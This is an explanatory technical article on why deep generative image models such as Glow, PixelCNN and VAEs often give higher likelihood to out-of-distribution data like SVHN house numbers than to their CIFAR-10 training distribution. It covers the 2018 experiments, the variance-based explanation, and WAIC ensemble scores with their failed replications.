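# Deep generative models that assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution data

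## Density models and the expectation that unfamiliar inputs get low likelihood (1994–2017)

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the probability distribution behind a dataset and can produce new examples resembling the data. Many such models also give any input a likelihood, which is its probability or probability density under the trained model. Researchers long expected data from the source the model was trained on (in-distribution data) to get high likelihoods, and data from any other source (out-of-distribution, or OOD, data) to get low ones. In 2018 several groups found the opposite on common image datasets. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. This reversal, called the likelihood paradox, matters for safety because engineers had hoped to use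 low likelihoods to detect inputs that a system cannot handle.

### A classifier always answers

The hope grew out of a practical problem. A classifier that sorts images into ten classes outputs ten probabilities that sum to one, and it does so for every image, including one that belongs to none of the ten. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, a paper on whether such networks could ever suit safety-critical systems, explained what the outputs mean. They estimate posterior probabilities, which Bayes' theorem gives as

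P(class | x) = p(x | class) · P(class) / p(x)

Here P(class) is the overall frequency of the class and p(x) is the density of the input x across all classes. Dividing by p(x) makes the outputs sum to one, but it also removes information about how common inputs like x are.

For example, suppose two equally frequent classes have single-number inputs that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 and +1. Bishop's formula then gives the right-hand class a posterior of 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At x = 10 this is more than 99.9999%, although the density of the class there is only about 10⁻¹⁸. So even a perfect classifier can be almost certain in a region with practically no data. Bishop also described a "reject option", in which the system declines to classify an input whose largest posterior falls below a threshold and passes it to, say, a human expert. This catches inputs that lie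 between the classes, but not an input at x = 10, because its largest posterior is close to 1.

Trained networks are usually further from the ideal. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites Louizos and Welling's 2017 finding that rotating a handwritten digit could make a network predict a different digit with high confidence.

### Bishop's 1994 proposal

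The posterior does not include p(x), the density of the inputs. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop studied how a network's outputs become less reliable as its inputs become more novel. He proposed measuring novelty quantitatively by fitting a density model to the training inputs, and distrusting the network wherever that density is low. He tested the method on monitoring oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry several fluids at once. Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, addressed the problem of novel inputs in fault monitoring, where the available data often cover only some of the faults that can occur.

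The justification treats detection as a choice between two distributions, as Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, recount it. Suppose a fraction α of incoming inputs is OOD. Then

P(OOD | x) = α · p_out(x) / [α · p_out(x) + (1 − α) · p_in(x)]

The training data can be used to estimate p_in but not p_out. Bishop replaced p_out with a constant c, which amounts to assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly over a large region. The probability that an input x is OOD then depends on x only through p_in(x), and it exceeds one half when p_in(x) < αc/(1 − α). If one input in a hundred is novel (α = 0.01), the threshold is c/99. In practice, an engineer can set the threshold without knowing c or α, by lowering it until the rate of false alarms on ordinary data is tolerable.

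Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, later drew a stronger conclusion from Bishop's assumption that p_out is constant. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of hypothesis testing, a threshold on the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) detects the largest possible share of OOD inputs at every false-alarm rate. When p_out is constant, ranking inputs by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by low density, so no detector can outperform one that thresholds the correct density. The assumption was seldom stated, and later critics attacked it. *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018), which lists density thresholding among the standard approaches, did point out that the method is equivalent to assuming that novelties are uniformly distributed.

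Density models also had practical advantages over the alternatives. One alternative is to collect anomalies and train a second classifier to separate them from normal data. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) object in *WAIC, but Why?* that this requires having the anomalies in advance, which is a severe flaw when they are rare, as with medical seizures, or when an adversary designs them. Another is to use the uncertainty of the classifier that does the main task. They give the contrived example of a classifier that solves its task perfectly by looking only at the first pixel of each image. It will give confident answers on any images with the same first-pixel statistics, whatever the other pixels contain. A density model covers the whole input, so in principle it avoids this problem.

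### What the measures mean

A density is probability per unit of volume, so one gets a probability by multiplying it by a volume or integrating it over a region. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1, its density there is 10, which cannot be a probability. The chance that it falls between 0.02 and 0.03 is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. Nalisnick and colleagues note that the value of a density at a single image cannot be interpreted as a probability, though researchers still call its logarithm a log-likelihood.

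Maximum likelihood, the usual training method, adjusts a model's parameters until the average log-likelihood of the training data is as high as possible. That average splits into two parts, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, write it for the limit of unlimited data:

average log-likelihood = −KL(data ‖ model) − entropy(data)

Entropy is the average negative log-likelihood of a distribution under itself, roughly its irreducible unpredictability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra loss from using a model in place of the true distribution. For example, a source that emits A three times in four and B otherwise has an entropy of 0.811 bits per symbol. A model that gives A and B equal chances has an average loss of exactly 1 bit per symbol, so the KL divergence is 0.189 bits. Training can reduce the KL divergence to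 zero by moving the model's probability of A to 0.75, but the average loss can't fall below 0.811 bits. Since the entropy of the training data is fixed, maximising likelihood is the same as minimising KL divergence.

Much of the intuition that unfamiliar inputs get low likelihood came from the fact that a density must integrate to one over all possible inputs. A model that raises the density at the training points has to lower it somewhere else, and it seemed natural that this would include unrelated data.

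For images, researchers usually report bits per dimension (BPD), which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If a model gives such an image a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵², its BPD is 10,752/3,072, or 3.5. Lower BPD means higher likelihood, and small differences in BPD correspond to enormous differences in likelihood. An image of this size with a BPD one bit lower is 2³⁰⁷² times as likely. BPD also equals the number of bits per value that an ideal lossless compressor built on the model would need, compared with 8 for raw storage.

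Interpreting BPD as a compressed size requires care when the model outputs a density, because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A density model could place ever narrower and taller spikes on those integers and reach arbitrarily high likelihood, even on test images. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) describe the standard solution of adding random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. They show that the average log-density of the noisy images never exceeds the average log-probability of the original images under a matching discrete model. A density model's BPD on the noisy images is therefore an upper bound on the compressed size.

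AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random in-distribution one. Suppose two in-distribution images have anomaly scores of 1 and 3, and two OOD images have scores of 2 and 4. The OOD image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank in-distribution inputs as more anomalous.

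### Three families of model

Bishop's method needs a density model that works for the data, and a photograph has thousands of interdependent values. By 2017, three kinds of neural network could compute a likelihood, or something close to it, for data that complex.

Normalizing flows use an invertible function f, built from neural networks, that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size. Training pushes z towards simple Gaussian noise. The density of x then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

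log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term, the latent term, is the log-density of z under the Gaussian. The second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes volume around x. For example, in one dimension, f(x) = 2x doubles lengths, so the distribution of x is half as wide as the standard Gaussian and twice as tall. The standard Gaussian has a density of 0.399 at zero, so the density of x there is 2 × 0.399, or 0.798.

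Computing the determinant for a general function on 3,072 values would take a great deal of computation. Flows avoid this with coupling layers. Each layer splits its input in two and copies one half unchanged. From that half, neural networks compute a shift t and a log-scale s for every entry of the other half, and the layer multiplies each entry by e^s and adds t. The copied half is still available, so recomputing s and t from it reverses the step. The log-determinant is the sum of the s values. RealNVP stacks many such layers and reorders the entries between them. Glow (2018) replaced the fixed reordering with a learned one. To draw a sample, the user runs Gaussian noise through the layers in reverse.

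Autoregressive models need no inverse. They rely on the chain rule of probability:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

PixelCNN, the best-known example for images, predicts the values of an image in a fixed order, each from those before it. If it assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 to the three values of a tiny image, the image's probability is their product, 1/16, which is 4 bits, or 1.33 BPD. When the predictions are probabilities over the 256 possible pixel values, the result is a true probability and the problem of spikes does not arise. Language models work the same way, with words or pieces of words in place of pixels.

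A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that each image arises from a short hidden vector z. A decoder network gives p(x | z), and the likelihood of x is an average of this over every possible z, which nobody can compute exactly. The VAE therefore trains an encoder q(z | x) that guesses which hidden vectors could have produced x, and uses the bound

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

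The expectation measures how well the decoder reconstructs x from values of z sampled from the encoder. The KL term, which is subtracted, measures how far the encoder's distribution over z is from the prior p(z). If the reconstruction term is −90 and the KL term is 15, the log-likelihood is at least −105. The gap between the log-likelihood and this bound depends on how closely the encoder approximates the true posterior p(z|x).

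Generative adversarial networks, the fourth well-known family of the period, produce samples without giving any usable likelihood, and so they fall outside Bishop's scheme.

Most of the experiments on these models draw on a handful of small-image datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour |
| SVHN | House numbers from Google Street View | 32 × 32, colour |
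| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, greyscale |
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing | 28 × 28, greyscale |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | Colour, scaled to suit the experiment |

### Why confidence was high by 2017

Flows and autoregressive models allow exact likelihood computation, which removed the error that came from estimating likelihoods. For many earlier models, researchers could only approximate the likelihood, often with Parzen windows, which involved drawing samples from the model, placing a small Gaussian on each one, and scoring test data under the sum of the Gaussians. Theis and colleagues showed that this method could score a poor model above the true distribution. On MNIST, a crude model made with k-means clustering scored 313 nats (units of natural logarithm), while samples from the true distribution scored only 243.

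The new models also produced convincing images, and Choi and colleagues describe dramatic improvement over a few years on images, video and language. Besides anomaly detection, accurate densities promised to help with tasks such as active learning (choosing which examples to label next) and detecting drift in the data a system receives. The workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) met in Long Beach, California, on December 8, 2017. NeurIPS (2017) lists David Blei, Zoubin Ghahramani, Katherine Heller, Tim Salimans, Max Welling and Matthew Hoffman, all prominent in probabilistic machine learning, for its panel. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, the panel discussion again raised the idea of fitting a density to the inputs and refusing to predict where it is low.

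Nalisnick and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had tested how deep generative models behave on OOD inputs. The case for expecting low likelihoods on those inputs rested on Bishop's argument and the general quality of the models.

### Early warnings

Some of the evidence against relying on that general quality was already in print. Theis and colleagues argued that likelihood and the visual quality of a model's samples are largely independent in high dimensions. If a good model p is mixed with a useless one q, such as white noise, in the proportions 0.01p + 0.99q, 99% of the samples are noise. Yet the log-likelihood of any image falls by at most log 100, about 4.61 nats (0.002 BPD on CIFAR-10), while the gap between rival models on CIFAR-10 can be thousands of nats. Conversely, a model that stores the training images and adds imperceptible noise produces excellent samples but has a very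 poor likelihood on new images, so good samples were weak grounds for trusting a density.

Theis and colleagues did not consider OOD inputs, but their arithmetic applies to them too. Let q be an excellent model of house numbers and p an excellent model of CIFAR-10. The mixture loses no more than 0.002 BPD on CIFAR-10 test images, so it is about as good as p by the field's main measure, yet it also gives house numbers a high likelihood. This artificial example shows that a strong test score does not determine the likelihoods a model assigns to other data.

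They also fitted a single round Gaussian to data in separate clusters. Minimising KL divergence produced a wide Gaussian that covered all the clusters and put a good deal of its probability in places with no data. KL divergence heavily penalises a model for giving a real data point almost no probability, but only indirectly for placing probability where there is no data. They advised evaluating a generative model directly on its intended application.

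More direct warnings came from research on sharpening low-resolution images (Sønderby and colleagues, 2017) and on speech synthesis (van den Oord and colleagues, 2018). According to Nalisnick and colleagues, both papers had noted that generative models often give their highest likelihood to constant inputs. For an image model, a constant input is a picture in a single flat colour. A set of animal and vehicle photographs contains no such pictures, yet a detector built with Bishop's method would accept one as the most normal image.

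## The 2018 experiments that found the opposite

In October 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues ran the missing test. They trained Glow on one image dataset and computed its likelihoods for test images from another dataset in the same format, expecting the unfamiliar images to score lower. To fit the model on one graphics card, they used 8 steps per level instead of the original 32. It was still a competitive density model, with 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images compared with 3.35 for the full-size version.

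| Glow trained on | Images scored | BPD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.262 |

The CIFAR-10 model's average BPD was 1.075 lower on SVHN house numbers than on CIFAR-10 test images. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats. An SVHN image with the average score therefore has a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a CIFAR-10 test image with the average score. The gap is also about ten times the 0.11 BPD difference between the small and full-size Glow models. For clothing and digits, the gap is 1.125 BPD, or 882 bits over the 784 values in an image.

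### Other datasets and other models

The same thing happened with larger and more varied training data. A Glow model trained on CelebA faces gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, gave higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes) than to ImageNet. RealNVP models showed the same pattern.

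Nalisnick and colleagues then trained a PixelCNN and two VAEs on CIFAR-10. All three gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, though the gap was probably smallest for PixelCNN. VAEs give only a bound on the likelihood, but this can't explain the reversal because flows and PixelCNN compute the likelihood exactly. Invertibility can't explain it either, since only flows require it. The cause must be something the three families share, or something in the data.

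The effect disappeared when the training and test datasets were swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihood, as Bishop's method requires, and one trained on MNIST did the same with FashionMNIST. An engineer who tested only these pairs would have concluded that the method worked. Datasets with simple content do not always produce the effect either. The first draft of the paper used NotMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces, instead of the FashionMNIST in the final version. A Glow trained on NotMNIST gave NotMNIST test images 1.790 BPD and MNIST digits 2.222, which is the expected order, although the two histograms overlapped considerably.

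### Looking for a fault in the experiment

The histogram of SVHN log-likelihoods was shifted to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram as a whole, so a few extreme images were not responsible for the gap in the averages. The model also assigned SVHN higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images it had trained on, and CIFAR-10 training and test images differed by only 0.078 BPD, so overfitting does not explain the gap either. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows with different random starting points left the result nearly unchanged.

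The structure of flows seemed a more likely cause. Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the two terms of the log-likelihood separately for the CIFAR-10 model. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the log-determinant, which corrects for stretching, was much higher for SVHN and outweighed it. There was also a theoretical reason to distrust the log-determinant, because maximum likelihood rewards a large determinant and therefore favours functions that magnify small differences between inputs. Many older training methods deliberately penalise this sensitivity.

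To test the suspicion, they built a Glow whose coupling layers only add a shift t and never multiply by e^s. The only stretching left comes from the matrices U_k with which Glow mixes the channels at each step k. For an image of height h and width w,

log |det ∂f/∂x| = h · w · Σ_k log |det U_k|

The right-hand side does not depend on the content of the image, so the log-determinant now adds the same constant to every score and cannot affect the ranking. SVHN still scored higher than CIFAR-10. The BPD curves for the two datasets never crossed while this model trained, so stopping the training early would not have helped.

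In the constant-volume model, the whole gap must come from the latent term, which had not seemed to cause it in the ordinary Glow. Changing the architecture can therefore move the gap from one term to the other, so splitting the likelihood into its two terms is a poor way to find the cause.

Constant images gave the most extreme result. The CIFAR-10 model gave a flat mid-grey image 0.589 BPD, far lower than for any of the real datasets, and the FashionMNIST model gave an all-black one 0.339. This confirmed for Glow the effect reported in the papers on image sharpening and speech synthesis. The CIFAR-10 model did assign extremely low likelihood to random noise, which got 15.773 BPD, nearly twice the 8 bits that raw storage needs.

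### House numbers under a model of house numbers

A Glow model trained on SVHN gives SVHN test images 2.057 BPD, compared with 2.389 from the model trained on CIFAR-10. The difference of 0.332 BPD is about 1,020 bits per image. Because the entropy of SVHN is the same for both models, the whole difference is in KL divergence. KL divergence cannot be negative, so the CIFAR-10 model's divergence from the SVHN data must be at least 1,020 bits per image, which makes it a bad model of house numbers by this measure.

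A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can model images of house numbers badly and still assign them high likelihood, because those images take few bits to encode. Under models trained on their own datasets, house numbers take 2.057 bits per dimension (BPD) and CIFAR-10 photographs take 3.464, a difference of 1.407. Using the CIFAR-10 model for the house numbers adds 0.332 BPD, which leaves the gap of 1.075 that Nalisnick and colleagues observed. MNIST digits follow the same pattern. They take 1.696 BPD less than clothing images when each has its own model, and using the clothing model for the digits adds 0.571.

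This arithmetic also helps explain the asymmetry. When a model trained on SVHN scores CIFAR-10 images, the photographs already need 1.407 more BPD than SVHN images, and the penalty for using the wrong model adds to that gap. Both effects lower the likelihood of the unfamiliar images, as Bishop expected. The arithmetic doesn't explain why SVHN takes fewer bits than CIFAR-10, but Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that the cause was the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values.

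Images drawn from a model trained on CIFAR-10 never look like house numbers, even though the model assigns each house number a far higher density than a CIFAR-10 image. This is possible because the chance of drawing an image from a region depends on the region's volume as well as its density. In 3,072 dimensions, a region 0.47 times as wide as another along every axis has a volume about 10⁹⁹⁴ times smaller, which is enough to cancel the density advantage. Work on typical sets took up this point in 2019.

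### What other groups found in 2018

Several other groups were testing generative models as anomaly detectors at about the same time, and they measured different things. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2018), in *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?*, compared VAEs and generative adversarial networks with older methods on 35 datasets, none of them images. The older methods included nearest neighbours, which scores an input by its distance from the closest training examples. They ranked six methods on each dataset, with 1 as the best rank. When they chose each method's settings using the labelled test data, VAEs had an average rank of 2.07 and nearest neighbours 3.94. When they used only labels for the 1% of training examples that each method scored as most anomalous, nearest neighbours led with 2.14 and VAEs fell to 2.93. These results are reasons to doubt deep generative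 detectors in practice, but the study used reconstruction errors and discriminator outputs as scores, not likelihoods, and did not report the reversal.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, tested likelihoods from PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. They argued that the usual evaluation was too easy because researchers tuned a detector on the same kind of outlier that they later tested it on. They instead trained the model on one dataset, set the threshold using example outliers from a second, and tested on outliers from a third. Thresholding the PixelCNN++ likelihood did worse than random guessing in some settings, although the CIFAR-10 model was strong, at 2.98 bits per dimension. On every dataset, it also did worse than an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input.

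They did not use SVHN, so they did not see the most famous case. They suspected that the network approximates the likelihood only near the training data and is unreliable elsewhere. Their suspicion is hard to reconcile with the results of Nalisnick and colleagues, where five separately trained Glows and two other families of model all erred in the same direction. Their own autoencoder experiments seem more informative in hindsight. The reconstruction error of OOD images could be unusually low as well as unusually high, so they rejected inputs whose error was far from a central value in either direction, which improved accuracy.

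*Generative Ensembles for Robust Anomaly Detection* (Choi and Jang, 2018), the first version of *WAIC, but Why?*, reported the closest match. Choi and Jang trained a Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.075 on SVHN, an almost complete reversal of the correct ranking. The same Glow detected random noise perfectly and reached an AUROC of 0.938 on small ImageNet images. Nalisnick and colleagues had found that a model trained on ImageNet assigns higher likelihood to CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are another pair of datasets for which detection fails in only one direction.

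Choi and Jang also found the asymmetry in VAEs. A VAE trained on MNIST detected FashionMNIST as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 1.0, but one trained on FashionMNIST detected MNIST with an AUROC of only 0.404. They initially attributed this to a training fault in which the decoder learns to ignore the latent vector. In the revised paper, they reported that the reconstructed digits were barely recognisable, while the clothing was reconstructed properly. Yet the pixel-by-pixel reconstruction losses, which make up most of the likelihood, were about the same for both.

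Their most adversarial test started from random noise and changed it to raise its likelihood under one model. The AUROC on the resulting images was 0, meaning that the model assigned every one of them a higher likelihood than any genuine test image. As a remedy, they proposed a score based on disagreement among the models in an ensemble.

In December 2018, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich reported the reversal for PixelCNN++ in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, which introduced a method that trains detectors on example outliers. Before that extra training, their CIFAR-10 model had an AUROC of 0.158 on SVHN, where guessing would give 0.5. Catching 95% of the house numbers would have meant falsely flagging 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images. The average AUROC across the eight kinds of OOD data they tested was 0.658. It was 0.748 for Places365, a set of photographs of scenes, and 0.524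 for CIFAR-100. Gaussian noise gave 1.0, but noise in which every value is at one of its two extremes gave 0.442.

CIFAR-10 appears in most of these experiments, and it may be an unusually bad case. *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (2021) provides some evidence for this. Its corrected likelihoods came close to or exceeded the best published results on several image datasets, but worked poorly for a VAE trained on all of CIFAR-10. Training VAEs on single CIFAR-10 categories raised the average AUROC by 0.06 to 0.20, which suggests that the mixture of categories was partly responsible. The mixture is probably not the main cause of the reversal, however, because a Glow trained on CelebA, which contains only faces, still assigned higher likelihood to house numbers.

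## The first explanation and the first remedies: small variance, ensembles and outlier training

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that images of house numbers get high likelihoods because their pixel values have roughly the same average as those of CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around it. A model trained on the photographs must spread its density over their whole range of values, and images with pixel values near the middle of that range can get a higher density than the photographs. The researchers supported this explanation with an approximate formula for the difference in likelihood between two datasets.

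### Deriving the gap from variance

Let p be the model's density, p* the distribution of the training data and q the distribution of the OOD data. The paradox occurs when

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] > 0

A second-order Taylor expansion approximates log p near some point x₀ by a constant, a slope and a curvature:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of log p at x₀, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives there. Averaging over a dataset turns the last term into ½ Tr(HΣ), where Σ is the average of (x − x₀)(x − x₀)ᵀ and the trace, Tr, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The constant log p(x₀) is the same for both datasets, so it cancels in the subtraction. If both datasets also have their mean at x₀, the slope terms average to zero and Σ is the ordinary covariance matrix. What remains is

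gap ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

Around a peak, log p curves downwards, so H is negative. If the OOD data also have the smaller variance, both factors are negative, so the gap is positive.

For example, if a model has learned a standard Gaussian in one dimension, the curvature of log p is −1 everywhere. OOD data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 then score ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375 nats higher on average than the training data. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference is 1,152 nats. If the model has instead learned the Gaussian with variance 0.25, the curvature is −4, and data with variance 1 score 1.5 nats lower per dimension on average. The formula therefore reproduces both the reversal and the asymmetry between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

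For a flow, H is the sum of the curvatures of the latent term and the log-determinant. In the constant-volume Glow, the log-determinant is the same for every image, so it has no curvature. The latent term is a Gaussian with variance σ², and Nalisnick and colleagues calculate that its curvature in colour channel c is −α_c²/σ². Here α_c is the product, over all steps of the flow, of the sum of row c in each matrix that mixes the channels.

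The variances of the three channels, added up over all pixel positions, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Putting them into the formula gives

gap ≈ (1/2σ²) · [12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²]

The model's weights appear only as squares, so no choice of weights can make this expression negative. Training could therefore change the size of the gap but not its direction. The same holds if a Laplace or logistic distribution replaces the Gaussian, because the logarithms of those densities never curve upwards. This fits the earlier findings that the gap persisted throughout training and in all five members of an ensemble.

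The explanation also fits the likelihood ordering of other datasets. ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN have nearly the same means, but ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest. A Glow model trained on ImageNet gives SVHN the highest likelihood and ImageNet the lowest.

### Greying the images

If this explanation is right, reducing the variance of an image should raise its likelihood. This is easy to test by moving the pixel values towards mid-grey (128). When Nalisnick and colleagues did this, the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose. Moving every pixel all the way to 128 produces the flat grey image that had scored higher than any real dataset.

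The effect also occurs in models other than Glow. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a flow on CIFAR-10 by flow matching, a newer method that moves noise to data along a continuous path, and scored corrupted versions of the test images. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.19 for detecting images with reduced contrast, so these images usually received higher likelihoods than the originals.

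Greying an image reduces its variance, but it also shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels and leaves fewer distinct pixel values, either of which might raise the likelihood. In experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, Gaussian blur, which acts mainly on the differences between neighbouring pixels, gave an AUROC of 0.20, about the same as reduced contrast. Overall variance is therefore unlikely to be the only property that matters. Later work replaced variance with entropy, which also covers these cases.

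### How far the variance account reaches

Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion a crude approximation. It is accurate only near x₀, but the channel variances imply that a CIFAR-10 pixel value typically lies about a quarter of the full brightness range from its mean. The argument also assumes that the two datasets have equal means, but these differ by up to 38 of 256 brightness levels at some positions. Any difference brings back the slope term, which can have either sign.

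The formula for the constant-volume Glow also sets all covariances between different pixel values to zero, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and ignores any curvature from the shifts in the coupling layers. Neural networks produce these shifts, so they generally make the function f nonlinear, which could affect the sign of the gap. If f were linear, the model would be an ordinary Gaussian. The claim that the result holds for any weights is therefore well supported only for models close to this linear case. It does not cover the ordinary Glow, PixelCNN or the VAEs, all of which showed the reversal.

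The account is also better at predicting the direction of the gap than its size. Take the simplest possible model, in which every pixel value follows an independent Gaussian with CIFAR-10's variance for its channel. There are 1,024 positions per channel, so the formula gives

½ × 1,024 × (12.3/61.9 + 6.5/59.2 + 14.5/68.1) ≈ 267 nats

That is about 0.13 BPD, whereas the gap measured with the ordinary Glow was 1.075 BPD. A model that uses the correlations between pixels has much sharper curvature in some directions, so it could produce a larger gap. But the covariances that the derivation sets to zero would matter a great deal in such a model.

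### An ensemble score that should not have worked

If the high likelihoods were errors of individual models, several models might reveal them by disagreeing. Choi and colleagues built a detector on this idea using the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which Watanabe introduced in 2010 to estimate how far a model's fit to its training data overstates its fit to new data. For a single input x, their score is

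WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models

Low WAIC scores count as anomalous. In theory, the models should be samples from a Bayesian posterior, meaning the range of parameter settings that are plausible given the training data, but in practice Choi and colleagues trained five models on the same data from different random starting points. Suppose two models give one image log-likelihoods of −100 and −102, and another image −80 and −100. The second image has the higher mean, −90 against −101, but its variance is 100 and the first image's is 1. Subtracting the variance from the mean gives WAIC scores of −102 for the first image and −190 for the second, so the second image now looks more anomalous.

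Averaging the likelihoods, as Nalisnick and colleagues had done with five Glow models, changes the score much less. The average of five densities is at least a fifth of the largest, so its logarithm is at most log 5, or 1.6 nats, below the largest log-density. This can't reverse a gap of over two thousand nats that all the models share. The failure of the plain average therefore did not rule out that a score penalising disagreement between the models could work.

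Choi and colleagues nevertheless argued that WAIC should fail. In high dimensions, a model can have its highest density at a point near which it almost never generates samples, such as the centre of a Gaussian. They fitted ten Gaussians to slightly different subsets of samples from a Gaussian and computed WAIC at increasing distances from the centre. The score was highest at the centre and fell steadily outwards, as the likelihood does. Since Glow places SVHN images closer to the centre of its latent space than CIFAR-10 images, WAIC should have accepted the SVHN images.

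WAIC detected SVHN images perfectly, raising the AUROC from 0.075 with one Glow to 1.00. For CelebA, the AUROC rose from 0.756 to 0.997, and for VAEs trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST digits, it rose from 0.423 to 0.766. WAIC also caught all the noise images that Choi and colleagues had optimised to fool a single model. It did not help with upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs, where the AUROC stayed at 0.50. The improvement on SVHN came from the variance term, since the five Glows' likelihoods varied more on SVHN and CelebA than on CIFAR-10. Choi and colleagues suggested that likelihoods on out-of-distribution images depend heavily on a model's starting point and settings, but they presented the result as a puzzle.

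### The replications

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, could not reproduce the WAIC result. With five Glow models they trained themselves, the WAIC scores of SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images or were higher. They had used a different optimiser from the original work and had not stopped training early based on validation data, but changing either made no difference. They also objected that nobody had rigorously argued why WAIC should measure whether an input fits a distribution.

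Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested WAIC with five autoregressive models in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. With FashionMNIST as the training data and MNIST as the out-of-distribution data, it reached an AUROC of 0.221, better than a single model's 0.089 but well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also trained models on DNA from known bacteria and tried to detect DNA from bacteria discovered later. WAIC scored 0.628 on this task, and the plain likelihood scored 0.626.

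Bomatter and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with five flow-matching models.

| Study | Model | Training data → OOD data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Glow | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.075 | 1.00 |
| Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.095 | 0.146 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 |
| Choi and colleagues | VAE | FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
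| Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.089 | 0.221 |

Bomatter and colleagues also found that WAIC performed worse than likelihood in cases where likelihood had worked. For models trained on SVHN, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.980 with likelihood to 0.745 with WAIC, and on CelebA from 0.999 to 0.736. The variance across the five models largely overlapped for familiar and unfamiliar images, so the models' scores did not differ more on unfamiliar images, as WAIC requires them to.

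The results may differ so much partly because the score's variance term grows with the square of the disagreement between models, while likelihood gaps between datasets grow in proportion to the log-likelihoods. Five models that agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10 would need a standard deviation of only about 48 nats on SVHN, or 0.02 BPD, to cancel the 2,290-nat advantage that SVHN had in the first Glow experiment. Small differences in training could plausibly produce or remove a spread of that size.

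After replications had failed, a comparison table in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) still listed WAIC at 1.000 on SVHN and 0.766 on MNIST, the values Choi and colleagues had reported. By then Alemi, one of WAIC's proponents, had joined Morningstar, Ham and colleagues in writing *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020). They wrote that WAIC does not address the problem with high-dimensional likelihoods and may be unreliable more broadly. The perfect score on SVHN probably depended on some unidentified detail of the original five Glow models.

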